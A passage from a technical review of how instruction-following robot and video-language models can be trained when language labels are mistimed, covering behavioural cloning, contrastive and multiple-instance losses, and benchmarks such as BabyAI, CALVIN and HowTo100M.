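# Training objectives that tolerate mistimed language labels

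## Why language labels and behaviour fall out of step, and what training must recover

An instruction-following agent takes a sentence as input and produces actions, such as moving a robot arm or a character in a simulated world. The obvious way to train one is for somebody to choose an instruction and demonstrate it, so that the agent can learn to copy the demonstration. Alternatively, the agent, or a person steering it, can act first, and a teacher then writes an instruction that the behaviour would have satisfied, called a hindsight instruction. For example, if a robot is told to fetch a cup but pushes a plate instead, its behaviour is still a good demonstration of pushing a plate, and the teacher can label it that way.

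*Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (2024) formalizes the idea. In each round, the agent receives an instruction and responds with a trajectory, the sequence of its observations and actions. The teacher replies with the instruction that best describes that trajectory. The agent sees only this instruction, not the probabilities the teacher would have given to others. Over many rounds, it learns a mapping from instructions to trajectories.

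When one sentence describes a whole trajectory, it cannot be mistimed. Labels can be mistimed in long recordings, where an agent does many things in a row and each sentence belongs to only one contiguous stretch, or window. Temporal misalignment is a mismatch between the window that carries a label and the time when the described behaviour occurred. It is hard to avoid because a person describing a robot as it works needs a moment to recognise the action and another to say it, while a cook on video often names a step before starting it.

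Much of the research on this problem uses narrated video, which has pictures and speech but no record of motor commands. Results on such data concern retrieval (finding the clip that fits a sentence) or localisation (finding when a described event happens). Success at these tasks does not guarantee success at control (acting on the sentence).

### Labelling play after the fact

Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, turned hindsight instructions into a recipe for robot manipulation. They started from about seven hours of "play", in which people steered a simulated arm around a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, three buttons and a block, and had no assigned task. Cutting this stream into overlapping windows of one to two seconds gave about 10 million of them. The pairing procedure is short:

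1. Draw a window of play at random.
2. Show it to an annotator and ask which instruction would take the robot from the first frame to the last.
3. Store the window and the sentence as a training pair.

Lynch and Sermanet did this for 10,000 windows. Annotators watched each clip in a loop, with its first and last frames beside it, and typed one sentence answering the question "How do I go from start to finish?" They were told to describe only the main actions, in words that would lead another person to produce a similar video.

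The ten thousand windows with language labels are 0.1% of the total. In all the others, the last frame served as a goal image, and a single policy (the function that maps observations and a goal to the next action) learned from both kinds of goal. At test time it received only text. It succeeded on 68.6% of single instructions across 18 tasks. On 925 chains of four instructions it scored 52.1%, which Lynch and Sermanet plot as the share of subtasks completed, not of chains finished.

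A label written just after watching a clip cannot arrive late, but the clip's edges may not match those of the behaviour, because the procedure places them at random in the stream. The collected labels include "do nothing" and "drop the object on the table and reach for the door handle". The second describes two behaviours in a clip of at most two seconds, and training attaches the whole sentence to every step of the clip.

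Goal images cannot be mistimed, because each one is the last frame of its window. More than 99% of the windows had such a goal, so the policy could learn most of its motor control from them. A recipe that relied more on language would have less of this protection. How much less is unclear, because the experiments compare data sources and language encoders but do not vary label timing.

### Five kinds of mismatch

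"Misaligned" covers several different errors, and a remedy for one can be useless or harmful against another.

- The window may be shifted. It has the right length but starts too early or too late, as when a teacher speaks live.
- The window may be too wide, so that it takes in part of a neighbouring behaviour, or too narrow, so that it cuts off the reach before the grasp.
- The text may have no matching behaviour. People in how-to videos greet their viewers and mention what they would have done with a bigger oven.
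- The behaviour may have no text. The arm idles, or the teacher does not bother to mention that it closed the door.
- The descriptions may come out of order. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *BabyAI*, built a small formal subset of English in which "put a red ball next to the green box after you open the door" is a valid instruction. It names the later action first.

Real data contain a mix of these mismatches. By a common estimate, about half of the clip–narration pairs in HowTo100M, a large collection of narrated how-to videos, do not match. Looking a few seconds to either side will often fix a shifted window, but a greeting has no matching behaviour to find, so the only sensible option is to discard the text. Requiring labels to follow the order of events helps a lot when they do follow it, but adds new errors when the teacher mentions steps out of order, as can happen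 with phrases like "after you".

### Six clips and three late labels

For example, suppose a recording has six clips of equal length. The robot opens a drawer in clips 1 and 2, idles in clip 3, picks up a red block in clips 4 and 5, and puts the block in the drawer in clip 6. The teacher supplies three correct sentences in the correct order, but each arrives one clip late.

| Clip | What happens | Correct label | Label in the data |
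|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | opens the drawer | "open the drawer" | none |
| 2 | opens the drawer | "open the drawer" | "open the drawer" |
| 3 | idles | none | "open the drawer" |
| 4 | picks up the red block | "pick up the red block" | none |
| 5 | picks up the red block | "pick up the red block" | "pick up the red block" |
| 6 | puts the block in the drawer | "put it in the drawer" | "pick up the red block" |
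| after the end | no recording | none | "put it in the drawer" |

With a delay of one clip, only two of the four labelled clips have the right label. The delay also causes other errors from the list above. The third sentence now has no matching behaviour, and clips 1 and 4, where the opening and the picking up begin, have no text. The third sentence is also unclear on its own, because a reader needs the second sentence to know that "it" means the red block.

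### Behavioural cloning and the contrastive loss

Two training objectives recur throughout this literature. Both take the recorded pairing of text and behaviour as given.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the observation and, here, the instruction. With $s_t$ for the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $l$ for the instruction, the loss over a dataset $D$ of labelled windows $\tau$ is

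$$L_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,l)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, l)\Big].$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ assigns a probability to every action, and the loss falls as the recorded action becomes more probable. Each step in the window counts fully as an example of $l$.

A contrastive loss involves no actions. It trains one network $f$ that turns a clip into a vector and another, $g$, that does the same for a sentence, and it raises the similarity of matching pairs relative to non-matching ones. In the single-positive form, a batch holds $M$ clips $v_1,\dots,v_M$ with their sentences $l_1,\dots,l_M$, and each clip has exactly one correct partner, the sentence that came with it. With $s_{ij} = c\,\cos(f(v_i), g(l_j))$ for the similarity of clip $i$ and sentence $j$, where $c$ is a learned scale, the loss is

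$$L_{\mathrm{con}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij})} + \log\frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ji})}\right].$$

The left-hand term trains the model to pick the right sentence for a given clip, and the right-hand term trains it to pick the right clip for a given sentence. Every other combination in the batch counts as wrong.

Mees, Hermann and Burgard (2022), in *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, added this contrastive loss to cloning for a simulated robot arm because the policy confused coloured blocks, whose instructions often differ in one word. The policy completed an average of 2.64 out of five chained instructions with the loss and 2.29 without it. This is an encouraging result about control, but the instructions in their data were already aligned with the observations.

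A mistimed pair causes two errors under the same loss. Suppose a batch contains clip 6 of the example under its wrong label, "pick up the red block", and a correctly labelled clip from another recording with the sentence "put it in the drawer". Training then raises the similarity between clip 6 and its wrong label, and lowers the similarity between clip 6 and "put it in the drawer", which describes it correctly. Retrieval can tolerate a fair amount of this, more than cloning can, because it only needs the correct sentence to rank first, and occasional wrong pairs shrink the margin without changing the order.

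### What mistimed labels do to a cloned policy

Fix one state $s$ and one label $l$. Among the training steps at $s$ that carry $l$, suppose that a share $1-e$ really belong to $l$ and a share $e$ belong to the next instruction, $l'$. Write $p(a \mid s,l)$ for the distribution of actions that demonstrators take at $s$ when they are carrying out $l$. The cloning loss at this state is the cross-entropy between the recorded actions and the policy, and it is lowest when the two distributions are equal. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the policy therefore becomes

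$$\pi^*(a \mid s,l) = (1-e)\,p(a \mid s,l) + e\,p(a \mid s,l').$$

The model learns a mixture of $1-e$ parts the right behaviour and $e$ parts the wrong one. More data with the same late labels will not help, because this mixture minimises the loss, and a larger dataset only gives a more precise estimate of it.

The share $e$ is not the same everywhere. Let $\epsilon$ be the overall share of steps labelled $l$ that belong to $l'$, let $d(s)$ be the frequency of state $s$ among the correctly labelled steps, and let $d'(s)$ be its frequency among the mislabelled ones. Then

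$$e(s) = \frac{\epsilon\, d'(s)}{(1-\epsilon)\, d(s) + \epsilon\, d'(s)}.$$

When $\epsilon = 0.2$, $e$ is also 0.2 at a state equally common among mislabelled and correctly labelled steps. At a state four times as common among the mislabelled steps, $e$ is 0.5. At a state that the mislabelled steps never visit, $e$ is zero, and the policy there is as good as if every label had been on time. The harm is greatest where the two tasks involve similar states, which is mostly near the boundary, since one task begins where the last one ended. In the six-clip example, clip 5 ends and clip 6 starts with the robot holding the red block in the air. Both clips are labelled "pick up the red block", so a policy cloned from these labels will sometimes lift the block and carry straight on to the drawer.

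The harm depends on how the policy chooses its actions. If it samples them, then at $e = 0.2$ it gets through five such steps without a wrong action only about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). A wrong action doesn't necessarily make the task fail, and Lynch and Sermanet observed that policies trained on play tend to recover from early mistakes. A policy that always takes the most probable action does better, at least when each task has one right action at $s$, because it chooses correctly until $e$ passes one half. Beyond that point, it always chooses wrongly. The worst case may be a continuous action modelled by a single bell curve, because the mean lands between the two motions and may work for neither task.

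Variety in task order helps somewhat. If "pick up the red block" is followed in different recordings by $K$ different tasks, equally often and with distinct actions, then each wrong action gets only $e/K$ of the probability. The right action remains the most probable as long as the contamination $e$ is below $K/(K+1)$, which is 80% when there are four possible next tasks. This benefit is absent when the robot always does the tasks in the same order.

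The five kinds of mismatch do very different amounts of harm in cloning. A window that is too wide brings in wrong actions, while one that is too narrow only loses examples, though these may be the ones that show how the task begins. Text without behaviour contaminates the whole of any clip it is attached to, whereas behaviour without text only reduces the amount of training data. Labels out of order do no harm as long as each is on the right window, because the cloning loss treats every pair separately. A late label contaminates the end of one window and cuts off the start of the next. In the example, the loss never trains the policy on how to begin opening a closed drawer, and no mixture formula describes what it will do there.

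Direct evidence on where to attach a hindsight instruction comes from reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from rewards. In *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Röder, Eppe and Wermter (2022) had a simulated arm reach for one of two objects. When it touched the wrong one, a program supplied the instruction that would have fitted. The study compared attaching that instruction to steps drawn from anywhere before the touch, to steps drawn from after it, and to the touch itself and the steps just before it. Using steps after the touch worked at least twice as well as using the touch and the steps just before it, and using steps from anywhere before the touch worked worst.

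So the choice of steps matters a great deal for control. This does not show that late labels are good, because the rules also changed which steps received a reward. The states after a touch resemble the goal, which helps an agent estimate the value of a state, but a cloned policy needs the actions that led up to the touch. The comparison also used three runs per setting.

Mistimed data doesn't show which label, if any, describes each step of a trajectory, so training must recover this assignment. If it were known, ordinary cloning would be enough. A single mistimed pair doesn't contain enough information to recover it, so training has to use context, such as the order of the labels or other recordings in which the same sentence appears next to different behaviour.

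### Chaining and recombination

Training aims to produce an agent that can follow instructions in combinations nobody demonstrated. This requires two different abilities. Chaining is following several familiar instructions one after another. Recombination is following an instruction whose parts appeared in training but never together, such as "push the blue block" after training on pushing red blocks and lifting blue ones.

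Mistimed labels threaten chaining and recombination in different ways. A chain starts each new instruction in the state where the previous one ended, which is where contamination is worst. Recombination requires "push" and "blue" to each have a stable meaning, and a label that regularly spills over into the next behaviour ties its words to things that only tend to follow the behaviour it names. A policy could therefore chain instructions well but recombine words badly. Lynch and Sermanet state that their tests with unfamiliar synonyms measure new ways of asking for the same behaviours, not new kinds of task.

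### BabyAI and CALVIN

BabyAI is a two-dimensional grid of rooms with doors, keys, balls and boxes. The agent sees an area of seven by seven cells and receives an instruction in the formal English mentioned earlier. The grammar combines four verbs (go to, pick up, open, put next to), some colours and locations, and the connectors "and", "then" and "after you" to generate about $2.48 \times 10^{19}$ sentences. BabyAI has 19 levels of increasing difficulty. A hand-written bot produces demonstrations, and a verifier checks whether the agent's actions fulfilled the instruction. The score is the share of tasks the agent solves within a step limit.

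After training on a million demonstrations per level, the cloned policies of Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues solved essentially all tasks in a single room, but only 77% of those on the hardest level, which mixes every skill. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) raised that to 90.4% with three minor changes to the network. With a language this large, many test sentences on the hardest level must be new to the agent. But the standard test draws them from the same generator as the training sentences and keeps no particular combination of words out of training, so a high score is weak evidence that the agent can recombine familiar words in new ways.

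CALVIN, the benchmark behind the contrastive result above, is closer to a real robot. Mees, Hermann and colleagues (2022), in *CALVIN*, simulated a seven-jointed arm at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a button, a switch and three coloured blocks, in four versions that differ in texture and layout. Three people produced about 24 hours of play, of which 1% carries language labels. The test consists of 1,000 chains of five instructions, drawn from 34 tasks and phrased in words absent from training. The policy gets the next instruction only after completing the current one, and the first failure ends the chain. The score is the mean number of instructions completed, from 0 to 5, which equals the sum

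$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} P(\text{the policy completes at least } k \text{ instructions}).$$

An early baseline that followed Lynch and Sermanet's method completed the first instruction in 48.9% of chains and all five in 0.08%, for a score of about 0.65.

This measures chaining with new wording, but the evaluator handles the switch from one instruction to the next. In BabyAI, an agent given a sentence with "then" must notice for itself that the first half is done. In CALVIN, the simulator detects success and the evaluator gives the next instruction. A policy that lifts the block and would carry it on to the drawer without being asked may not score any lower, because the next instruction can arrive before it gets there. A steep fall in success along the chain is not a sign of mistimed labels either, since the baseline's performance depended heavily on the arm's initial position, which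 changes as the chain goes on.

CALVIN's labels are well timed. A program compares the simulator's state at the first and last frame of a window, works out which task the robot completed in between, and attaches a matching sentence. The window can include some stray motion, but it contains the described event. BabyAI's demonstrations are even better aligned, since the bot starts each one from a known instruction. Studying mistiming on either benchmark therefore means introducing it. Hoepner, Tiddi and van Hoof (2025), in *Data Augmentation for Instruction Following Policies via Trajectory Segmentation*, did so by having the BabyAI bot solve ten tasks in a row, which gave them long recordings with a known instruction at every step. Adding randomly cut windows from these recordings to the training data made the policy worse.

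## Multiple-instance learning: several candidate labels for each clip

When a label may be a few seconds early or late, one remedy is to give each clip several candidate sentences from around the same time and require only that one of them fits. This is an application of multiple-instance learning, which *SafeMIL* (2025) defines in the usual way. A bag is a set of instances $x_1,\dots,x_K$, each with a hidden label $y_k$ that is 0 or 1. The learner sees only one label for the whole bag,

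$$Y = \max_k y_k,$$

which is 1 if at least one instance is positive and 0 if none is. For narrated video, an instance is a clip paired with a sentence, and training assumes that at least one pair in each bag matches. The instances have no order, so a bag does not record which sentence came first.

### How often narration fits the picture

The main dataset for testing this idea is HowTo100M. Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) built it by searching YouTube for 23,611 practical tasks from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and collecting 1.22 million narrated videos. They used each subtitle line as the label for the stretch of video in which it was spoken, which gave 136 million pairs without any manual labelling. On average, a clip lasts four seconds and its label has four words, excluding common words like "the".

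The estimate that about half the pairs match comes from 400 pairs that the team inspected by hand. In 51% of them, at least one object or action from the text was visible in the clip. This test is lenient, because "Now add the onions to the pan" passes if the clip shows a pan, even if nobody is adding onions.

Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022) judged the sentences more strictly in *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*. In 80 of the videos, ten hours in total, they marked which sentences described something visible and when it happened. Only 30% of the sentences described anything visible in the video, and 15% did so at the right time.

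With so little matching narration, many clips will have no correct sentence nearby. As a rough estimate, if each of five neighbouring sentences had an independent 15% chance of describing the clip, $0.85^5$, or 44%, of the bags would contain no correct sentence. The true figure could well be higher, since sentences further from the clip are less likely to fit it. The method therefore has to work even though the bag assumption is false for a large part of this dataset.

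### From one pair to a bag

*End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos* (Miech, Laptev and colleagues, 2019) includes the bag of candidate labels in a contrastive loss called MIL-NCE. The name is short for multiple-instance learning and noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a model to tell real data from artificial alternatives.

The starting point is the single-positive contrastive loss, in which each clip has exactly one correct sentence. The score of a clip $v$ and a sentence $l$ is the dot product $f(v)^\top g(l)$ of their vectors. Miech and colleagues treat the exponential of this score as proportional to the probability of seeing that clip and sentence together. The probability of seeing the clip with any one of $K$ different sentences is then the sum of the $K$ probabilities. Replacing the single term with this sum gives

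$$L = -\log\frac{P}{P+N}, \qquad P=\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k}, \qquad N=\sum_{j} e^{n_j},$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_K$ are the scores of the candidates and the $n_j$ are the scores of non-matching pairs. With $K=1$ this is the ordinary loss. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a subtitle line and a 3.2-second clip from around the time somebody spoke it.
2. Add the $K-1$ lines nearest in time as further candidates for the clip.
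3. Combine clips and sentences from different samples in the batch to get the non-matching pairs.
4. Compute the loss and update both networks.

The gradient determines how the model divides its learning among the candidates. Writing the loss as $L = -\log P + \log(P+N)$ and differentiating with respect to one candidate's score gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = -\frac{e^{s_k}}{P} + \frac{e^{s_k}}{P+N} = -\frac{N}{P+N}\cdot\frac{e^{s_k}}{P}.$$

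The factor $N/(P+N)$ is the same for every candidate and approaches 0 as the bag's total exponentiated score, $P$, outgrows that of the non-matching pairs, $N$. The factor $e^{s_k}/P$ is the candidate's share of the bag's total. If three candidates have scores of 2, 0 and −1, their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, and their shares are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The sentence the model already scores highest therefore gets 84% of the upward pull.

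At the start of training, the scores are close together and the pull is spread almost evenly across the candidates, but it concentrates on fewer of them as the model learns. The common factor also shrinks towards zero once any candidate scores clearly higher than the non-matching pairs. The loss then provides almost no training signal for the other candidates, including any that also describe the clip.

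Miech and colleagues compared the sum with three alternatives. Taking the maximum gives all the pull to the highest-scoring candidate, so scores of 2, 0 and −1 produce shares of 1, 0 and 0, and a tiny lead early in training is enough to exclude every other sentence. The attention variant averages the scores using weights from a separate final layer. Concatenation joins the candidates into one long text without choosing among them.

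### Bags for the six-clip example

In the six-clip example, where each sentence arrives one clip late, suppose each bag holds the sentence attached to its clip and the one nearest to it in time.

| Clip | What happens | Bag of two | Correct sentence present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | opens the drawer | "open the drawer", "pick up the red block" | yes |
| 3 | idles | "open the drawer", "pick up the red block" | no |
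| 5 | picks up the red block | "pick up the red block", "put it in the drawer" | yes |
| 6 | puts the block in the drawer | "pick up the red block", "put it in the drawer" | yes |

Three of the four labelled clips now have the correct sentence among their candidates, compared with two when each clip had a single label. Clips 1 and 4 are missing because this procedure only draws clips that a label covers. Clip 3 has no correct sentence in a bag of any size, but the loss still pulls it towards one of its candidates because there is no "none of these" option.

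Clips 5 and 6 have identical bags, so nothing in this recording shows which sentence belongs to which clip. Suppose the model scores clip 6 at 1 with "pick up the red block", because the gripper is holding the block, and at 0 with "put it in the drawer". The wrong sentence then has a share of $e/(e+1)$, or about 73%.

Other recordings can correct this. If the robot sometimes stacks the block after picking it up, and sometimes puts a different object in the drawer, "put it in the drawer" is the only sentence that keeps appearing with clips like clip 6. If the robot always puts the red block in the drawer right after picking it up, both sentences are candidates for both clips, and more data of this kind won't show which sentence belongs to which clip.

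### Better retrieval, but no better localisation

Miech and colleagues compared different numbers of candidates on several benchmarks. YouCook2 (cooking videos) and MSR-VTT (general YouTube videos) test retrieval. Given a text, the model ranks a pool of clips, and recall at 10 is the percentage of texts whose correct clip is in the top ten. HMDB-51 measures how well the video features alone distinguish 51 kinds of action.

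| Candidates per clip | YouCook2, recall at 10 | MSR-VTT, recall at 10 | HMDB-51, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.1 | 27.0 | 55.4 |
| 3 | 33.6 | 30.2 | 57.8 |
| 5 | 35.0 | 31.8 | 56.7 |
| 9 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 55.7 |
| 17 | 32.4 | 29.2 | 54.8 |
| 33 | 28.3 | 30.4 | 51.4 |

Three to five candidates worked best. An average HowTo100M video lasts 6.5 minutes and has 110 subtitle lines, so five lines cover about 18 seconds and 33 lines cover about two minutes. In two minutes a cook can finish one step and be well into the next, and on YouCook2 a bag of 33 lines did slightly worse than no bag.

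CrossTask tests localisation in videos of 18 tasks, such as changing a tyre. The model is given the name of each step and must find when it happens. The score is the percentage of steps that the model places inside the correct interval. In the comparison of methods, using a bag of candidate labels did not improve this score.

| Training | YouCook2, recall at 10 | MSR-VTT, recall at 10 | CrossTask, step recall |
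|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 29.1 | 27.0 | 35.6 |
| Five, concatenated | 31.9 | 30.8 | 35.2 |
| Five, maximum | 32.3 | 31.3 | 32.2 |
| Five, attention | 32.4 | 30.2 | 33.4 |
| Five, sum (MIL-NCE) | 35.0 | 31.8 | 34.2 |

The drop from 35.6 to 34.2 is too small to show that bags harm localisation. Raising the number of non-matching pairs from 256 to 512 lowered the single-candidate score by almost as much, from 36.5 to 35.6. But a gain of almost six points on YouCook2 came with no gain on CrossTask, which is a problem for anyone using the method to find the right window for a label.

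A likely reason is that the two tasks require the model to distinguish different things. Information about the surrounding video helps the model retrieve a clip from a large pool, and neighbouring sentences contain much of it. To localise a step, the model must distinguish moments within one video, but a bag groups sentences about different moments as possible matches for the same clip.

An experiment in the HowTo100M paper fits this explanation. Miech and colleagues drew half of the non-matching pairs from within the same video, so that the model could not succeed just by recognising the kitchen. Recall on CrossTask rose from 25.7 to 33.6. The score on YouCook2 also rose, from 18.1 to 24.8, so the explanation must be incomplete.

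Some other design choices in MIL-NCE had larger effects than the bag of candidates. With one candidate per clip, replacing the contrastive loss with separate yes-or-no classifications cut YouCook2 recall from 29.1 to 18.5. With five candidates, making non-matching pairs only from wrong sentences, and not from wrong clips, cut recall from 35.0 to 19.3. Increasing the number of non-matching pairs from 64 to 512 raised the single-candidate score from 26.0 to 28.8.

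The final model used a different video network and much larger batches. Without any hand-labelled video, it reached 51.2 on YouCook2 and 40.5 on CrossTask, both records at the time. The ablations suggest that the bag of candidate labels contributed little to the CrossTask record.

Later models have surpassed MIL-NCE. On the 80 videos that Han and colleagues annotated, the released MIL-NCE model placed 31.3% of the sentences describing something visible at a correct moment. Han and colleagues then trained a network on its features that processes 64 seconds of video and narration together. This network placed 45.8% correctly when trained on the original, mistimed timestamps, and 49.4% after a further stage that corrected them. *Learning to Ground Instructional Articles in Videos through Narrations* (2023) reached 66.5%, even though its model had to search the whole video for each sentence.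 The rise from 31.3% to 45.8% suggests that much of MIL-NCE's weakness came from a lack of context, since it compares each sentence with only about three seconds of video.

### How a bag goes wrong

Training pushes each candidate's score up in proportion to its share, so an early lead tends to grow. If the scores could change independently, the gap between two candidates would widen at a rate proportional to the difference between their shares. In practice, the same networks score every clip, so training on other recordings can correct an early mistake, unless the same mistake recurs across recordings.

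An experiment in the HowTo100M paper's appendix tested whether a model's own scores can be used to filter out irrelevant narration. Miech and colleagues kept only the half of each video's pairs that the current model scored highest, and recall at 10 on MSR-VTT fell from 29.6 to 25.2. Keeping a random half gave 28.8, so the loss of data explains little of the drop. The random half also did better on YouCook2, by 0.7 points. Selecting by score was probably worse than selecting at random because it favoured pairs the model already handled well. The team's explanation is that a shallow model trained on so much data is fairly robust to noisy pairs and has little to gain from filtering.

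MIL-NCE is less strict than this filter, because a low-scoring sentence still has a small influence on training. But a model that learns from its own guesses can still go wrong. Han and colleagues found that two networks correcting timestamps by mutual agreement could settle on the same fixed times regardless of content. They prevented this by generating the corrections with slowly updated copies of the networks.

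A bag also contains no information about order, so the model can match clips to sentences in the wrong order without any penalty. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Sentence Temporal and Semantic Relations in Video Activity Localisation*, checked an earlier model that located each sentence of a description separately. More than 65% of the pairs of moments it chose contradicted the order of their sentences. That model learned by reconstructing sentences rather than from bags, but its training didn't penalise wrong order either. Huang and colleagues added such a penalty, a simple method related to the order-preserving alignments used elsewhere.

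Another weakness is that the model learns almost nothing from a sentence that is a candidate for several neighbouring clips but has a small share in all of them. The method also doesn't check that a clip matches the whole sentence. If the word "drawer" is enough to rank the right clip above 512 random alternatives, few of which show a drawer, training does little to teach the model whether the robot is opening or closing it.

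### Bags that hold a whole video

MIL-NCE builds its bags from roughly correct timestamps, while weakly supervised grounding uses no timestamps. Its training data match each description to a whole video, and the model must learn to find the start and end of each event.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Temporal Adjacent Network for Language Grounding*, put every possible segment of the video in the bag. They divide a video into $N$ clips and consider every run of consecutive clips, which gives $N(N+1)/2$ segments, or 136 when $N$ is 16. A network gives segment $m$ and sentence $k$ a matching probability $p_{m,k}$. The probability for the video and its whole description is the maximum over both,

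$$p = \max_k \max_m p_{m,k},$$

and the loss is the ordinary one for yes-or-no classification,

$$L = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

Here $y$ is 1 for the video's own description and 0 for another video's. At test time, the model returns the highest-scoring segment.

This requirement is very weak, since one good match between a sentence and a segment satisfies it. Wang and colleagues drop a random sentence from each description during training so that the network can't always rely on the easiest one.

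Accuracy here is the overlap between the predicted and true segments, which is the length they share divided by the length they cover together. On Charades-STA, a set of indoor videos about 30 seconds long, the basic model reached an overlap of at least 0.5 for 21.6% of sentences, compared with 8.5% for random guesses and 39.8% for a similar network trained with hand-marked boundaries. At an overlap of 0.7, the figures were 9.0%, 3.0% and 23.3%. So the bag helps the model find roughly where an event is, but helps much less with where the event begins and ends.

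Wang and colleagues sharpened the boundaries by training the model on its own best segment as if it were a true label. A second output layer also learned from these guesses. This produced more close matches but fewer rough ones. The share of sentences with an overlap of at least 0.5 rose from 21.6% to 29.4%, while the share with at least 0.3 fell from 51.6% to 43.4%.

Even a prediction that counts as successful by this measure could harm a control policy cloned from the predicted segment. If the predicted and true segments are equally long and overlap by 0.5, a third of the steps in the predicted segment belong to some other behaviour. At an overlap of 0.7, the share is still 18%. These steps lie at the start or end of the segment, where wrong labels harm a cloned policy most.

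High scores on these benchmarks don't always reflect good localisation either. On DiDeMo, whose videos consist of six five-second clips, the basic model, the improved model and the fully supervised network all ranked the correct segment first in 19.40% of cases. Wang and colleagues found that their model tended to predict a single clip, and suggest this may explain the figure.

### Bags of robot behaviour

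Recent work on robots uses bags with a simpler kind of label. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) trains a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The training labels record only whether the whole trajectory failed, so the detector must find the signs of failure within it. Some earlier detectors copied the trajectory's label to every step, much as cloning attaches a mistimed sentence to every step in its window. According to the paper, the link between multiple-instance learning and failure detection in embodied agents had not been explored before. *SafeMIL* uses bags in imitation learning, to learn a safe policy from trajectories marked as undesirable.

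Neither method learns from language labels, and extending them to language would be a large step. In failure detection, every bag concerns the same yes-or-no question, and a successful trajectory is a fairly reliable negative bag. With instructions, the question differs for each sentence, and some sentences appear only once in the dataset. The negatives are also less reliable, because a sentence from another recording may describe the clip accurately.

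### What keyword matching means for recombination

The most worrying result for recombination is that MIL-NCE's text encoder ignores word order. The encoder looks up a vector for each of up to 16 words, passes every vector through the same layer, keeps the largest value in each dimension and applies one more layer. The largest value does not depend on where a word stood, so "put the red ball next to the green box" and "put the green ball next to the red box" get the same vector.

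Miech and colleagues compared this encoder with three that can represent word order. On YouCook2 it scored 35.0, against 26.7 for a one-layer Transformer, 16.8 for a GRU and 16.6 for an LSTM, two older networks that read a sentence word by word. NetVLAD, which also ignores word order, came close with 33.4. Replacing the word vectors with those of BERT, a language model that takes a word's context into account, reduced the score to 19.0. Miech and colleagues concluded that finding and matching the main keywords of a narration is enough most of the time.

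This may be due more to the data than to the loss. Subtitle lines are often sentence fragments with recognition errors, and the preprocessing removes common words, which usually include "after" and "in". Miech and colleagues attribute BERT's poor result to the difference between written web text and speech transcripts, and they did not fine-tune it. A better encoder might well help more with clean, complete instructions from a teacher. The retrieval benchmarks also contain few cases where reordering the same words changes the meaning, so a model that understands word order would gain little on them. Dedicated tests measure that ability better.

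Keyword matching can handle some new combinations of words. An encoder that processes words separately can produce a sensible vector for "push the blue block" even if "push" and "blue" never occurred together in training. It fails when the instruction depends on which word goes with which. For example, it cannot distinguish "the red ball and the green box" from "the green ball and the red box", so a policy that received only its vector would have to guess which one was meant.

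Even for "push the blue block", the model must have learned what "push" looks like, and training on bags of labels makes this less likely. Wang and colleagues observed that their classifier responds to distinct objects and tends to miss actions and postures, because objects are usually enough to match a video to its description. A policy most needs to learn verbs, since a drawer looks much the same whether the instruction is to open it or close it.

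*Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?* (2026) trains on verbs and nouns separately, using narrated first-person video. Its verb loss counts every verb in a narration as a correct match, whereas multiple-instance learning would assume only that at least one verb in the bag is correct. Counting every verb is reasonable for a single, well-timed narration, but doing so for five neighbouring subtitle lines would teach the model that a clip shows every action mentioned in about 18 seconds.

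## Contrastive video-language training with wider or weighted time windows

Multiple-instance learning keeps each clip short and treats several sentences as candidate matches for it. A contrastive loss can also tolerate mistiming with a single sentence per clip if the designer pairs the sentence with more video, chooses non-matching pairs that are unlikely to match by accident, or counts a pair that is slightly mistimed as a partial match. These ideas come from research on video and sound, so the experiments tested retrieval and localisation, and none trained a policy.

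### Clips that loosely overlap the speech

Xu, Ghosh and colleagues point out in *VideoCLIP* (2021) that people rarely speak and act at the same moment. A cook may say "I am going to show you how to cook fried rice" well before putting rice in the wok. If training pairs text with video from exactly the same seconds, this sentence is matched with a clip of a person talking. The later clip of rice in a wok fits the sentence better, but it is treated as a non-match if it appears in the same batch.

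VideoCLIP loosens the pairing in three steps:

1. Pick a stretch of subtitle text.
2. Pick a random moment within the time it took to speak.
3. Grow a video clip around that moment to a random length of up to about 32 seconds.

Training uses the ordinary contrastive loss. A fixed network encodes about three seconds of video at a time, and a trainable Transformer processes these encodings together and averages its outputs into one vector for the clip.

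If clip lengths are uniform between 0 and 32 seconds, a clip includes a moment $d$ seconds from its centre with probability $1-d/16$, so half of the clips include behaviour eight seconds away. Over many draws, the random length acts as a weighting that is highest at the moment of speech and falls off on both sides. This suits narrators who are sometimes early and sometimes late, but if a teacher is always late, the weighting peaks after the behaviour being described.

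The behaviour also takes up a smaller share of a longer clip. A four-second action fills an eighth of a 32-second clip, and averaging pulls every position in the clip equally towards the sentence. The loss requires the model to detect that the action is somewhere in the clip, but not to locate it. This trade-off works well for retrieval. Xu and colleagues report that overlapping clips improved performance significantly, and that VideoCLIP outperformed all earlier models that had not trained on YouCook2 and some that had.

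### Windows sized from the density of narration

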